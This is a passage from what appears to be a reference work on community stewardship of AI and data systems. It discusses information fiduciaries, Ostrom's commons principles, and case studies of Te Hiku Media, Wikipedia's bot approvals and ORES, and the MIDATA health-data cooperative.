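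The duties Balkin proposed for companies are narrower than a doctor's. A company could still make money from data, but it could not betray the people who supplied it. He and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a map service that takes money from a pancake restaurant to send a driver past it, and tells the driver this is the best route.

Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe a duty to the company and its shareholders, and can't also be loyal to users if profits depend on watching those users closely and keeping them online. A doctor, by contrast, doesn't usually earn more by making patients compulsive. Khan and Pozen also feared that a flattering legal title would distract from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant firms or banning some kinds of advertising.

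Balkin answered that shareholders can't demand illegal profits, so a law requiring loyalty to users would take priority over shareholders' interests, as safety laws do. He is right about the law, but Khan and Pozen's argument about incentives is stronger, because a company makes thousands of small design decisions and a court might examine one of them three years later.

Loyalty can also be hard to define. One lawyer for GPT-4o's users could argue that loyalty required OpenAI to keep a model they relied on, while another could argue that it required the company to withdraw a model that flattered them. A legal duty is still worth having as a minimum, since it would give people grounds to sue over a plain betrayal like the one in the map example. But it leaves all the power with the company, so it can't replace a steward.

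### Ostrom's principles

Anyone designing a cooperative or commons is likely to come across the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for studying how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had shared resources for centuries without ruining them, which economists had often assumed was impossible unless a government or private owner took charge. Ostrom drew eight principles from the communities that lasted.

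| Principle | Applied to a shared AI system | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Decide who counts as a member and what they share | Poor, since one person's data reveals facts about others |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Set thresholds and instructions for each place | Poor for a general model used everywhere |
| A say for those affected | Let users vote on changes | Good if the users can find each other |
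| Monitors who answer to members | Appoint auditors and publish their findings | Good, but it takes skill |
| Penalties that grow | Move from a warning to a pause to ending the contract | Good if the operator has agreed |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Provide an appeal that takes days | Good |
| Freedom to organise | Get officials to recognise the group | Depends on the law |
| Layers of organisation | Link local groups to a national body | Good |

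The third, fourth and fifth principles would improve almost any oversight group. The principles that fit poorly all do so because people who use AI systems can't find and stop problems as directly as the villagers in Ostrom's cases, who could walk to the forest, see who had cut too much, and stop them. People who use a chatbot can't see its errors without the kinds of test described earlier, and the provider may be on another continent.

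AI systems also differ from fisheries in the dangers they face. Each fish that one boat catches is lost to the others, so the communities Ostrom studied had to limit use. A model's weights don't wear out with use, so its users have more to fear from a bad update, a sudden withdrawal or someone using the system against them. Rules about fair shares don't help with any of these. Money, computing time and the patience of the volunteers who check the system can still run out, and most members will be tempted to leave the checking to someone else. Ostrom's advice applies directly to this problem. The group should share the work by rota or pay for it, and make sure it gets done.

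### Who checks the steward?

Stewardship may only shift members' blind trust from the provider to a trustee, since a trustee who understands data law and machine learning will know far more than they do. As Hu (2026) writes in *Kami of the Commons*, "The stewards need stewards." Hu's case is extreme, a three-hour workshop in which 15 people imagined AI agents looking after families, archives and food supplies, and it provides no evidence of how often human stewards go wrong. But human stewards pose the same problem, and as O'Neill said of guardians, it has no complete answer.

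Under a good arrangement, members who don't know whether a trustee chose the right statistical test can still see whether she published the results by the promised date, whether she explained why she rejected their advice, and who paid her. They can also hire a second expert for a week each year to review a sample of her decisions. Terms of two or three years give members a regular chance to replace her without proving misconduct. Hu also wants people to be free to leave any steward, which helps when there is another one to join.

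Even with these checks, members still rely on experts, as a patient who gets a second opinion still relies on doctors. But a steward who wants to deceive them has to get past checks by several people on fixed dates, and can lose the job. If the terms set no such dates and provide no way to remove the steward, the objection is correct, and members would do better with an outside group that doesn't claim to act for them.

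### Deciding between the forms

The right form of stewardship depends on what people need to control. Delivery riders who want to know how an app sets their pay need their records, so a data trust or cooperative can help them immediately. Patients who use a health service's chatbot need a say over its instructions, updates and shutdown, which only the health service or a law can give them. Their steward might be a board inside the service, made up mostly of patients, with a contract that stops the service from quietly overruling it.

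The form of stewardship should depend partly on whether people can leave. Competition between trusts keeps trustees accountable only if members can switch without losing much. People claiming benefits can't choose another office, so they need the power to remove a steward who fails them.

The choice depends partly on whether enough users will take part. A cooperative suits people who already meet, such as members of a union or a patients' association. Half a million strangers who use the same chatbot are unlikely to run one. Trustees with narrow written duties, overseen by a panel drawn by lot, would probably serve them better.

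A group choosing a form of stewardship should ask who will be paying for it in ten years and what those funders could threaten. If the operator provides the money, it should pay several years in advance. If members provide it, the group should work out what happens when half of them stop paying.

Finally, a steward with a copy of the model, or a contract with a second supplier, can keep a service running if the system stops during a dispute. A steward with only data rights should tell members before they join that it can't do this.

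## Stewardship in practice: Te Hiku Media, Wikipedia and MIDATA

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, holds the recordings its community gave and the speech-recognition models it trained on them. Wikipedia's editors decide which automated tools may change the encyclopedia, although a foundation owns the servers. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, govern a store of health data that outside researchers analyze. All three have been running for more than ten years.

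### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a charity in the far north of New Zealand that belongs jointly to five local iwi, or tribes, according to RNZ, the national public radio broadcaster. It has been on air since 1990 and has a large archive of recordings of native speakers. Transcribing them by hand was slow, so Te Hiku decided to train software to do it.

Te Hiku staff began by recording elders, whose speech is closest to that in the archive, but they needed far more voices, so they asked the public to read phrases aloud. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced over 300 hours of labelled speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. That averages about seven minutes per person. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) describes how Te Hiku used the recordings to build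 the first automatic speech recogniser for Māori, and calls the journey one of "community, trust, and sovereignty".

People gave their recordings under the Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori word for guardianship. The licence makes Te Hiku the guardian of the recordings and limits their use to purposes that benefit Māori, whereas most open licences let anyone reuse the material. Te Hiku Media argues that colonisation has held back Māori people's ability to innovate, and that by simply opening access to their tools and data "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

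The terms depend on how recordings reach Te Hiku Media. People who practise their pronunciation with its Rongo app make Te Hiku the guardian of whatever they share, and Te Hiku may use it to improve its models. Under a separate version of the licence, someone who sends an interview to Kaituhi, Te Hiku's transcription service, remains the guardian of that interview and decides whether Te Hiku may learn from it. In both cases Te Hiku keeps control of the speech-recognition software. A community can therefore use Kaituhi without giving up its recordings, but it gets no say over the model.

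Te Hiku's data may be used only in ways that fit Māori values and customs and help to revive the language. According to ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, every product must also have a positive impact for Māori people, and the licence covers all partnerships with outside bodies. If Te Hiku agrees to a request, it and the applicant can attach conditions. The conditions for using RNZ's recordings with Te Hiku's tools forbid rebroadcasting or reusing the material except as agreed, and require a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names that have fallen out of use. That review is sensible lay oversight, since an elder who knows the old names can spot a mistake that a programmer would miss.

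But words like "benefit" leave a lot to judgment. A foreign company that offers free Māori dictation might help the language while making speakers dependent on its product. When Lionbridge, an American firm that collected speech data for technology companies, sought Māori recordings, Te Hiku refused. Many contributors would probably have agreed with that decision, but they did not vote on it. A contributor from one of the five iwi belongs to a community that owns the charity, whereas one from the South Island must rely on the licence and Te Hiku's reputation. A public list of requests, with the decision and reasons for each, would let both contributors check whether Te Hiku treats similar requests alike.

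#### How accurate the software is

In *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, Cleary (2024) reports that the software is 92% accurate and, citing Time magazine, that it outperforms similar attempts by large technology companies. She gives no figures for those companies, so the size of the gap is unclear.

If the 92% figure refers to words, the software gets about 8 in every 100 wrong. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute says 9,000 in an hour, so an hour's transcript would contain around 720 mistakes. That is good enough for finding the part of a recording where an elder talks about fishing, but anyone who wants to quote her would need to check the recording itself.

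A group would check the comparison by running the same recordings through both systems, using speakers whose voices were in neither system's training data. It would need many speakers, because a system that struggles with one person's accent repeats the same mistakes. The recordings should also sound like the archive. Most of the training speech came from people reading set phrases, while elders in conversation speak faster and interrupt each other.

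#### Keeping the recordings out of other models

The licence binds people who agree to it, but it does little to stop a company that copies Māori speech from the internet without asking. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech-recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, and its paper lists nearly 1,400 hours labelled as Māori. The true amount may be smaller, because software assigned the labels and OpenAI found that most of the translation data labelled as Welsh was really English. Te Hiku Media called Whisper "another case study in Colonisation" in the title of its critique.

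OpenAI has not published a list of the recordings, so Te Hiku can't tell whether its broadcasts are among them. A court might treat the copying as a breach of copyright, but Te Hiku would first have to prove that its broadcasts were copied. Closing the archive to the public would protect it better from copying, but the station exists to get people speaking Māori, and it would reach fewer learners.

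#### Who pays

The New Zealand government is the main funder of Papa Reo, Te Hiku's project to build language tools that other small communities can use. In 2019, Scoop reported the award of NZ$13 million over seven years. The funding is due to run out in 2027. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Papa Reo as the only project of its kind not led by a university. An earlier government-backed grant paid for the transcription tool, which Te Hiku built with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science.

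Te Hiku also relies on software from abroad. Its first recogniser used DeepSpeech, a program from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. It later moved to a toolkit from NVIDIA, the American chip company. Te Hiku depends on these suppliers much less than it would if it sent recordings to a company's servers, because both toolkits are open source and it can keep its copies. The government could do Te Hiku more harm by not renewing the grant than NVIDIA could.

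### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia has used bots, programs that edit articles automatically, for most of its history. They fix broken links, warn vandals and undo obvious damage. Volunteers decide which bots may run, because a faulty one can spoil thousands of articles before anyone notices.

English Wikipedia's bot policy requires a bot to be harmless and useful, have approval, use its own account and have a responsible operator. The separate account lets anyone see everything the bot has done. A volunteer Bot Approvals Group supervises the process on behalf of the other editors.

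An operator who wants to run a bot on Wikipedia posts a public request that describes the task and how the program works. Anyone may comment, including people without an account. According to Wikipedia's guide, the discussion has to settle whether editors want the task done and whether the program does it properly. Most audits described so far in this reference check only whether a system works properly. Seattle's mayor restarted the camera expansion after a report that had not settled whether the cameras were wanted.

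If the request looks sound, a member of the approvals group orders a trial. *Bots/Requests for approval/CopyPatrolBot* (2024) records one for a bot that looks for text copied from elsewhere. Editors were discussing the request by 20 February 2024. On 13 March a member of the group allowed a 30-day trial and asked the operator to report back. On 30 April, ten weeks after the first comment, the same member was still asking for the operator's help. The delay is long for a volunteer who has already written the program, but it does the encyclopedia almost no harm.

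A trial can't rule out rare faults. By the rule of three, a bot that makes 300 edits without a mistake could still make up to about 1,000 bad ones in a year of 100,000. Wikipedia can tolerate this risk because it keeps every old version of every page, and an editor who spots a bad change can undo it in seconds. A benefits office needs much stronger evidence before it lets software act, because a family that misses rent when its benefit stops for a month can't reverse that afterwards.

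*BAG, CU nominations* (2008), an article in the Signpost, the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write, reports that in May 2007 one editor proposed abolishing the approvals group as "a rather massive bureaucracy". The group survived but began a trial of open membership, which let anyone join who had run or written bots, had programming experience, and understood both the bot policy and the group's role. The trial ended the following February, after a self-nominated member hurriedly approved a bot that broke the policy. Editors then started to discuss nominations on the page where they choose administrators. Open membership had lasted less than a year, though letting anybody comment has worked for nearly two decades since.

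### ORES, which scored edits

On Wikipedia, bots catch crude vandalism. Volunteers look for other damage by reading recent changes, but there are far too many to read them all. From 2015, a system called ORES helped by scoring each edit on how likely it was to be damaging. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers, operated ORES.

Halfaker and Geiger (2019) contrast ORES with the usual approach, in which developers make the most accurate classifier they can and wrap it in a finished product that users have to treat as a black box. ORES published its scores so that anyone could use them in their own tools. One volunteer could write a tool that listed doubtful edits for people to read, and another could write a bot that undid the worst ones. The bot needed a high threshold, but the list could use a low one because a wrong flag would waste only a few seconds of somebody's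 time.

Volunteers also supplied the training data by labelling thousands of edits. They judged whether each edit damaged the article and whether the person had meant well. Intent matters because a newcomer who breaks a table by accident needs a friendly message rather than the warning a vandal should get. Michigan's unemployment agency would have avoided much of its trouble if its software had distinguished honest mistakes from deliberate fraud.

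People without access to a model can still help find its errors. On the Italian Wikipedia, volunteers kept a page of edits that ORES had wrongly marked as damaging, and they noticed that many contained the word "ha". It means "has" in Italian, but ORES had treated it as laughter, a sign of somebody fooling around. The developers could then fix the fault, which an average accuracy figure would not have revealed but any Italian speaker could see from a couple of dozen examples.

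Editors also complained that ORES was biased against people who edited without an account. The developers switched to a different type of model, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Some bias is hard to avoid because people without accounts commit more vandalism, so a model that uses account status will also send more of their honest edits for review.

Halfaker and Geiger say that under their approach, classifiers are as provisional and open to criticism as Wikipedia's articles. Halfaker led the team that built ORES, so their account is not neutral. The Foundation's staff also still decided which corrections to make. But the Italian case supports their claim, because the complaints led to repairs.

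The Foundation has since replaced ORES with Lift Wing, a platform for running many models. Its newer models estimate the risk that editors will reverse an edit. They learn from past reversals, so volunteers don't have to label thousands of edits for each language, which makes it practical to serve small editions with few volunteers. But like a benefits model trained on past investigations, they can reproduce old prejudices, in this case against newcomers, and their training data doesn't include volunteers' judgments of whether those newcomers meant well.

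### The AI summaries of 2025

In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a two-week trial of AI-generated summaries for some people reading Wikipedia on their phones. The summaries, generated by Aya, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, would appear above the article in simpler language and be labeled as unverified.

Many editors objected on a public discussion page. They feared that mistakes in the most prominent spot in an article would damage Wikipedia's reputation, which rests on sources that readers can check and text that anyone can correct. The Foundation paused the trial within days and said it would involve editors in any later plans.

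The bot policy had not given editors a say over the summaries because it covers programs that automate edits, while the summaries were a feature of the site, which the Foundation controls. Volunteers have to ask publicly for permission to run a bot, even for minor edits such as fixing commas, but the Foundation could prepare to put machine-written text above the article without going through that process. An oversight group should watch for the same gap when it negotiates its powers. If the rules mention only "automated decisions", for example, the operator may not have to consult anyone about an automated letter.

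Editors won anyway, because the Foundation depends on them. About 100,000 people edit the English Wikipedia in a typical month, mostly unpaid, and the articles would get worse if many of them stopped. Anyone may also copy the text, so a determined group could start a rival site. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, its users could cancel their subscriptions, but the company could replace anything they had contributed.

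Readers outnumber editors by thousands to one but had less influence over the summaries. Some readers, particularly those with imperfect English, might have welcomed a simpler introduction to a difficult article. Surveys have repeatedly found that more than four in five editors are men, so the editors who blocked the trial were a poor sample of the people it was meant to help. They were right that the Foundation should have asked them first, but the trial might have helped to show whether the summaries were useful to readers.

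The Wikimedia Foundation spent about $180 million running Wikipedia and its sister projects in the year to June 2024, and donations supplied most of its income. Volunteers help to choose about half of its trustees. Compared with protest, this gives editors a longer-term but slow way to influence the Foundation.

### MIDATA

MIDATA runs an encrypted platform where people in Switzerland can store health data and decide which researchers may use it. Researchers in Zurich and Bern founded MIDATA in 2015, and Onlineinfo.ch's company listing, *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, still showed it as active in June 2026. MIDATA's *Research & Partners* describes patients who record their weight and fitness at home after stomach surgery and share the figures with their doctor in Bern. It also describes patients with multiple sclerosis who take tests on a tablet so that doctors can follow the effect of treatment.

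#### Consent and votes

Anyone can hold a MIDATA account without joining the cooperative. Account holders control their own data, and members also control the organisation. MIDATA's *Statuten* (2019), its statutes, bar anyone, including the cooperative, from using a person's data without that person's explicit and informed consent, so a majority of members can't vote to release the records of a minority. The rule applies even with names removed. This goes further than most privacy law, which generally stops applying once data is anonymous.

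Members elect the board and can dismiss it. Each member has one vote and may also vote on behalf of one other member. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast, while changing the statutes, merging or closing down needs two thirds. Ten percent of the members can demand an extra meeting.

The statutes set no minimum attendance. If members cast 30 votes, 20 are enough to amend the statutes, and ten people could cast those 20 if each also held one proxy vote. They could use them to weaken the consent rule, which is part of the statutes, though Swiss data protection law would still apply.

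A research project passes through these steps:

1. The researchers propose a project and say which data they need.
2. An ethics council of three to seven people, whom the members elect, reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation with reasons. If its members disagree, it should set out both views.
3. The board decides whether to follow the recommendation and sets the financial terms.
4. Each account holder receives a request and accepts or refuses it.
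5. The researchers get the data of those who accepted. Account holders can stop sharing later, export their data or delete it from the platform.

The ethics council's role is advisory, which puts it low on the scale of powers described earlier. The board it advises also draws up the budget and so has a reason to approve a project that pays well. But the council has the unusual power to call an extraordinary general meeting and put the matter to the members, who can replace the board. It would rarely need to use this power for the board to take its advice seriously.

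Step 4 protects people only if they understand the request, and most will spend a minute or two on it. If someone later withdraws, deleting their record from the platform doesn't remove what a researcher has already learned from it or change the weights of a model trained on it.

#### Size and money

Ally Science, an app for recording pollen allergies, brought MIDATA its first large group of users, with 8,100 registered by July 2018. *Data cooperative*, an entry in the journal Internet Policy Review, says that health data cooperatives may be the largest and most successful kind so far, and names MIDATA as an example. This doesn't imply great size or success, since most data cooperatives are tiny and many have struggled to survive.

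The pages where MIDATA describes its organisation don't give the number of members, how many of them vote or how much it spends. Members can inspect the accounts for 20 days before the yearly meeting. According to MIDATA's *Frequently asked questions*, membership costs 40 Swiss francs, paid once, which covers part of the cost of meetings and financial audits. If all of those 8,100 app users had joined, their fees would have totalled 324,000 francs, which isn't enough for a cooperative to employ programmers for long.

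So MIDATA needs other income, and its statutes let it charge outsiders for using data with the account holders' consent. It pays nothing to the people who supply the data, and no dividends to members. MIDATA compares this to blood donation, and argues that payment could attract people who don't have the illness being studied or tempt them to make things up. The argument is reasonable for research, but it would be less convincing to a delivery rider who had hoped that pooling data would raise his pay.

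MIDATA's *Organization* shows how closely the cooperative depends on Bern University of Applied Sciences. The cooperative's president is a professor there, and its head of application development is a research associate. The president also belongs to the management that the board is supposed to supervise. One of the other four board members directs a Microsoft research laboratory and designed MIDATA's platform. These ties are not evidence of bad conduct, and a small organisation has to recruit experts where it can find them. But an oversight group would want to ask about them if it applied the first question from the audit checklist, about who chose whom and who pays.

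MIDATA has planned for its own closure better than most. MIDATA's *Cooperative* explains that the platform's software is open source, so another organisation could run it. If the cooperative closes, it has to invite everyone to export their data before deleting it, and any money left over goes to a non-profit with similar aims.

MIDATA's founders hoped people would keep all their health records there, but it has done less well at this. A person can open an account only by joining one of its projects, so for most people MIDATA is a careful way to take part in a study, and they have no reason to think about it once the study ends.

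### How the three compare

| | Te Hiku Media | Wikipedia's editors | MIDATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people control | Recordings and models, through a charity | Which bots may edit | Their own data, and the cooperative if they join |
| Who approves a new use | Te Hiku | Bot Approvals Group, after open discussion | The board, then each account holder |
| How many take part | Over 2,500 signed up to record | About 100,000 edit each month, but few discuss bots | 8,100 users of one app by 2018 |
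| Main funder | New Zealand government | Donors | Not disclosed on its main pages |
| Outside technology | Open-source toolkits, now NVIDIA's | The Foundation's servers and models | Own open-source platform, with university staff |
| Weakest point | Companies can copy public broadcasts | Site features fall outside the bot policy | Ethics council only advises |

Te Hiku has the most control because it holds the data, trains the models and decides who may use them. It also asks its contributors to make the fewest decisions. MIDATA asks each person about each project but has no control over the models that researchers build afterwards. Wikipedia's editors come closest to controlling deployment, but only for tools that make edits.

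A group that copied one of these arrangements would therefore get only part of what it wanted. Drivers who pooled their pay records under MIDATA's rules could refuse to share them, but the app would still set their pay. A process like Wikipedia's for bots would require the company to explain each change to the pay formula and test it first, but the company would have no reason to agree to this unless the drivers could cost it money or a law required it.

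All three rely on a small core of people to do the skilled work, while many others contribute a few minutes each. This arrangement is probably unavoidable, and it fits Ostrom's advice about paying for monitoring or sharing it out. It also makes the number of participants a poor measure of how many people are monitoring.

### Systems run by a state or a large provider

People chose to join all three projects and gave them the speech, edits or health records they needed. A steward who treats contributors badly risks losing them. Benefit claimants have no such leverage, because if they left, they would lose their income and the fraud model would still be used on everyone else.

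The people involved in these cases also want broadly the same thing. Māori speakers and Te Hiku, for example, both want the software to understand Māori. With a fraud model, interests conflict, because honest claimants want fewer wrong flags and taxpayers want less fraud. Nobody in the three cases has had to decide how many innocent people a system may investigate for each guilty one. A board of claimants might choose a fairer threshold than officials would, or one so lenient that voters scrapped the benefit, and these cases don't help predict which.

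None of the three built a large general-purpose model. Wikipedia's ORES used small classifiers, and Te Hiku's software does one job in a language that large companies had neglected. When the Wikimedia Foundation wanted summaries, it used a company's model. A community could decide whether to use such a model, but retraining it would cost far more than Papa Reo has.

Te Hiku Media, Wikipedia and MIDATA have all survived. Some data cooperatives that closed after their first grant probably had equally good rules, so a new group can't judge how likely it is to last from these three cases.

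A public agency could still easily adopt some of their rules. For example, MIDATA's ethics council can call a meeting of the cooperative's members. If Amsterdam's Participation Council had been able to call a meeting of the elected city council, politicians could have debated the Participation Council's objection to Smart Check before the pilot began.
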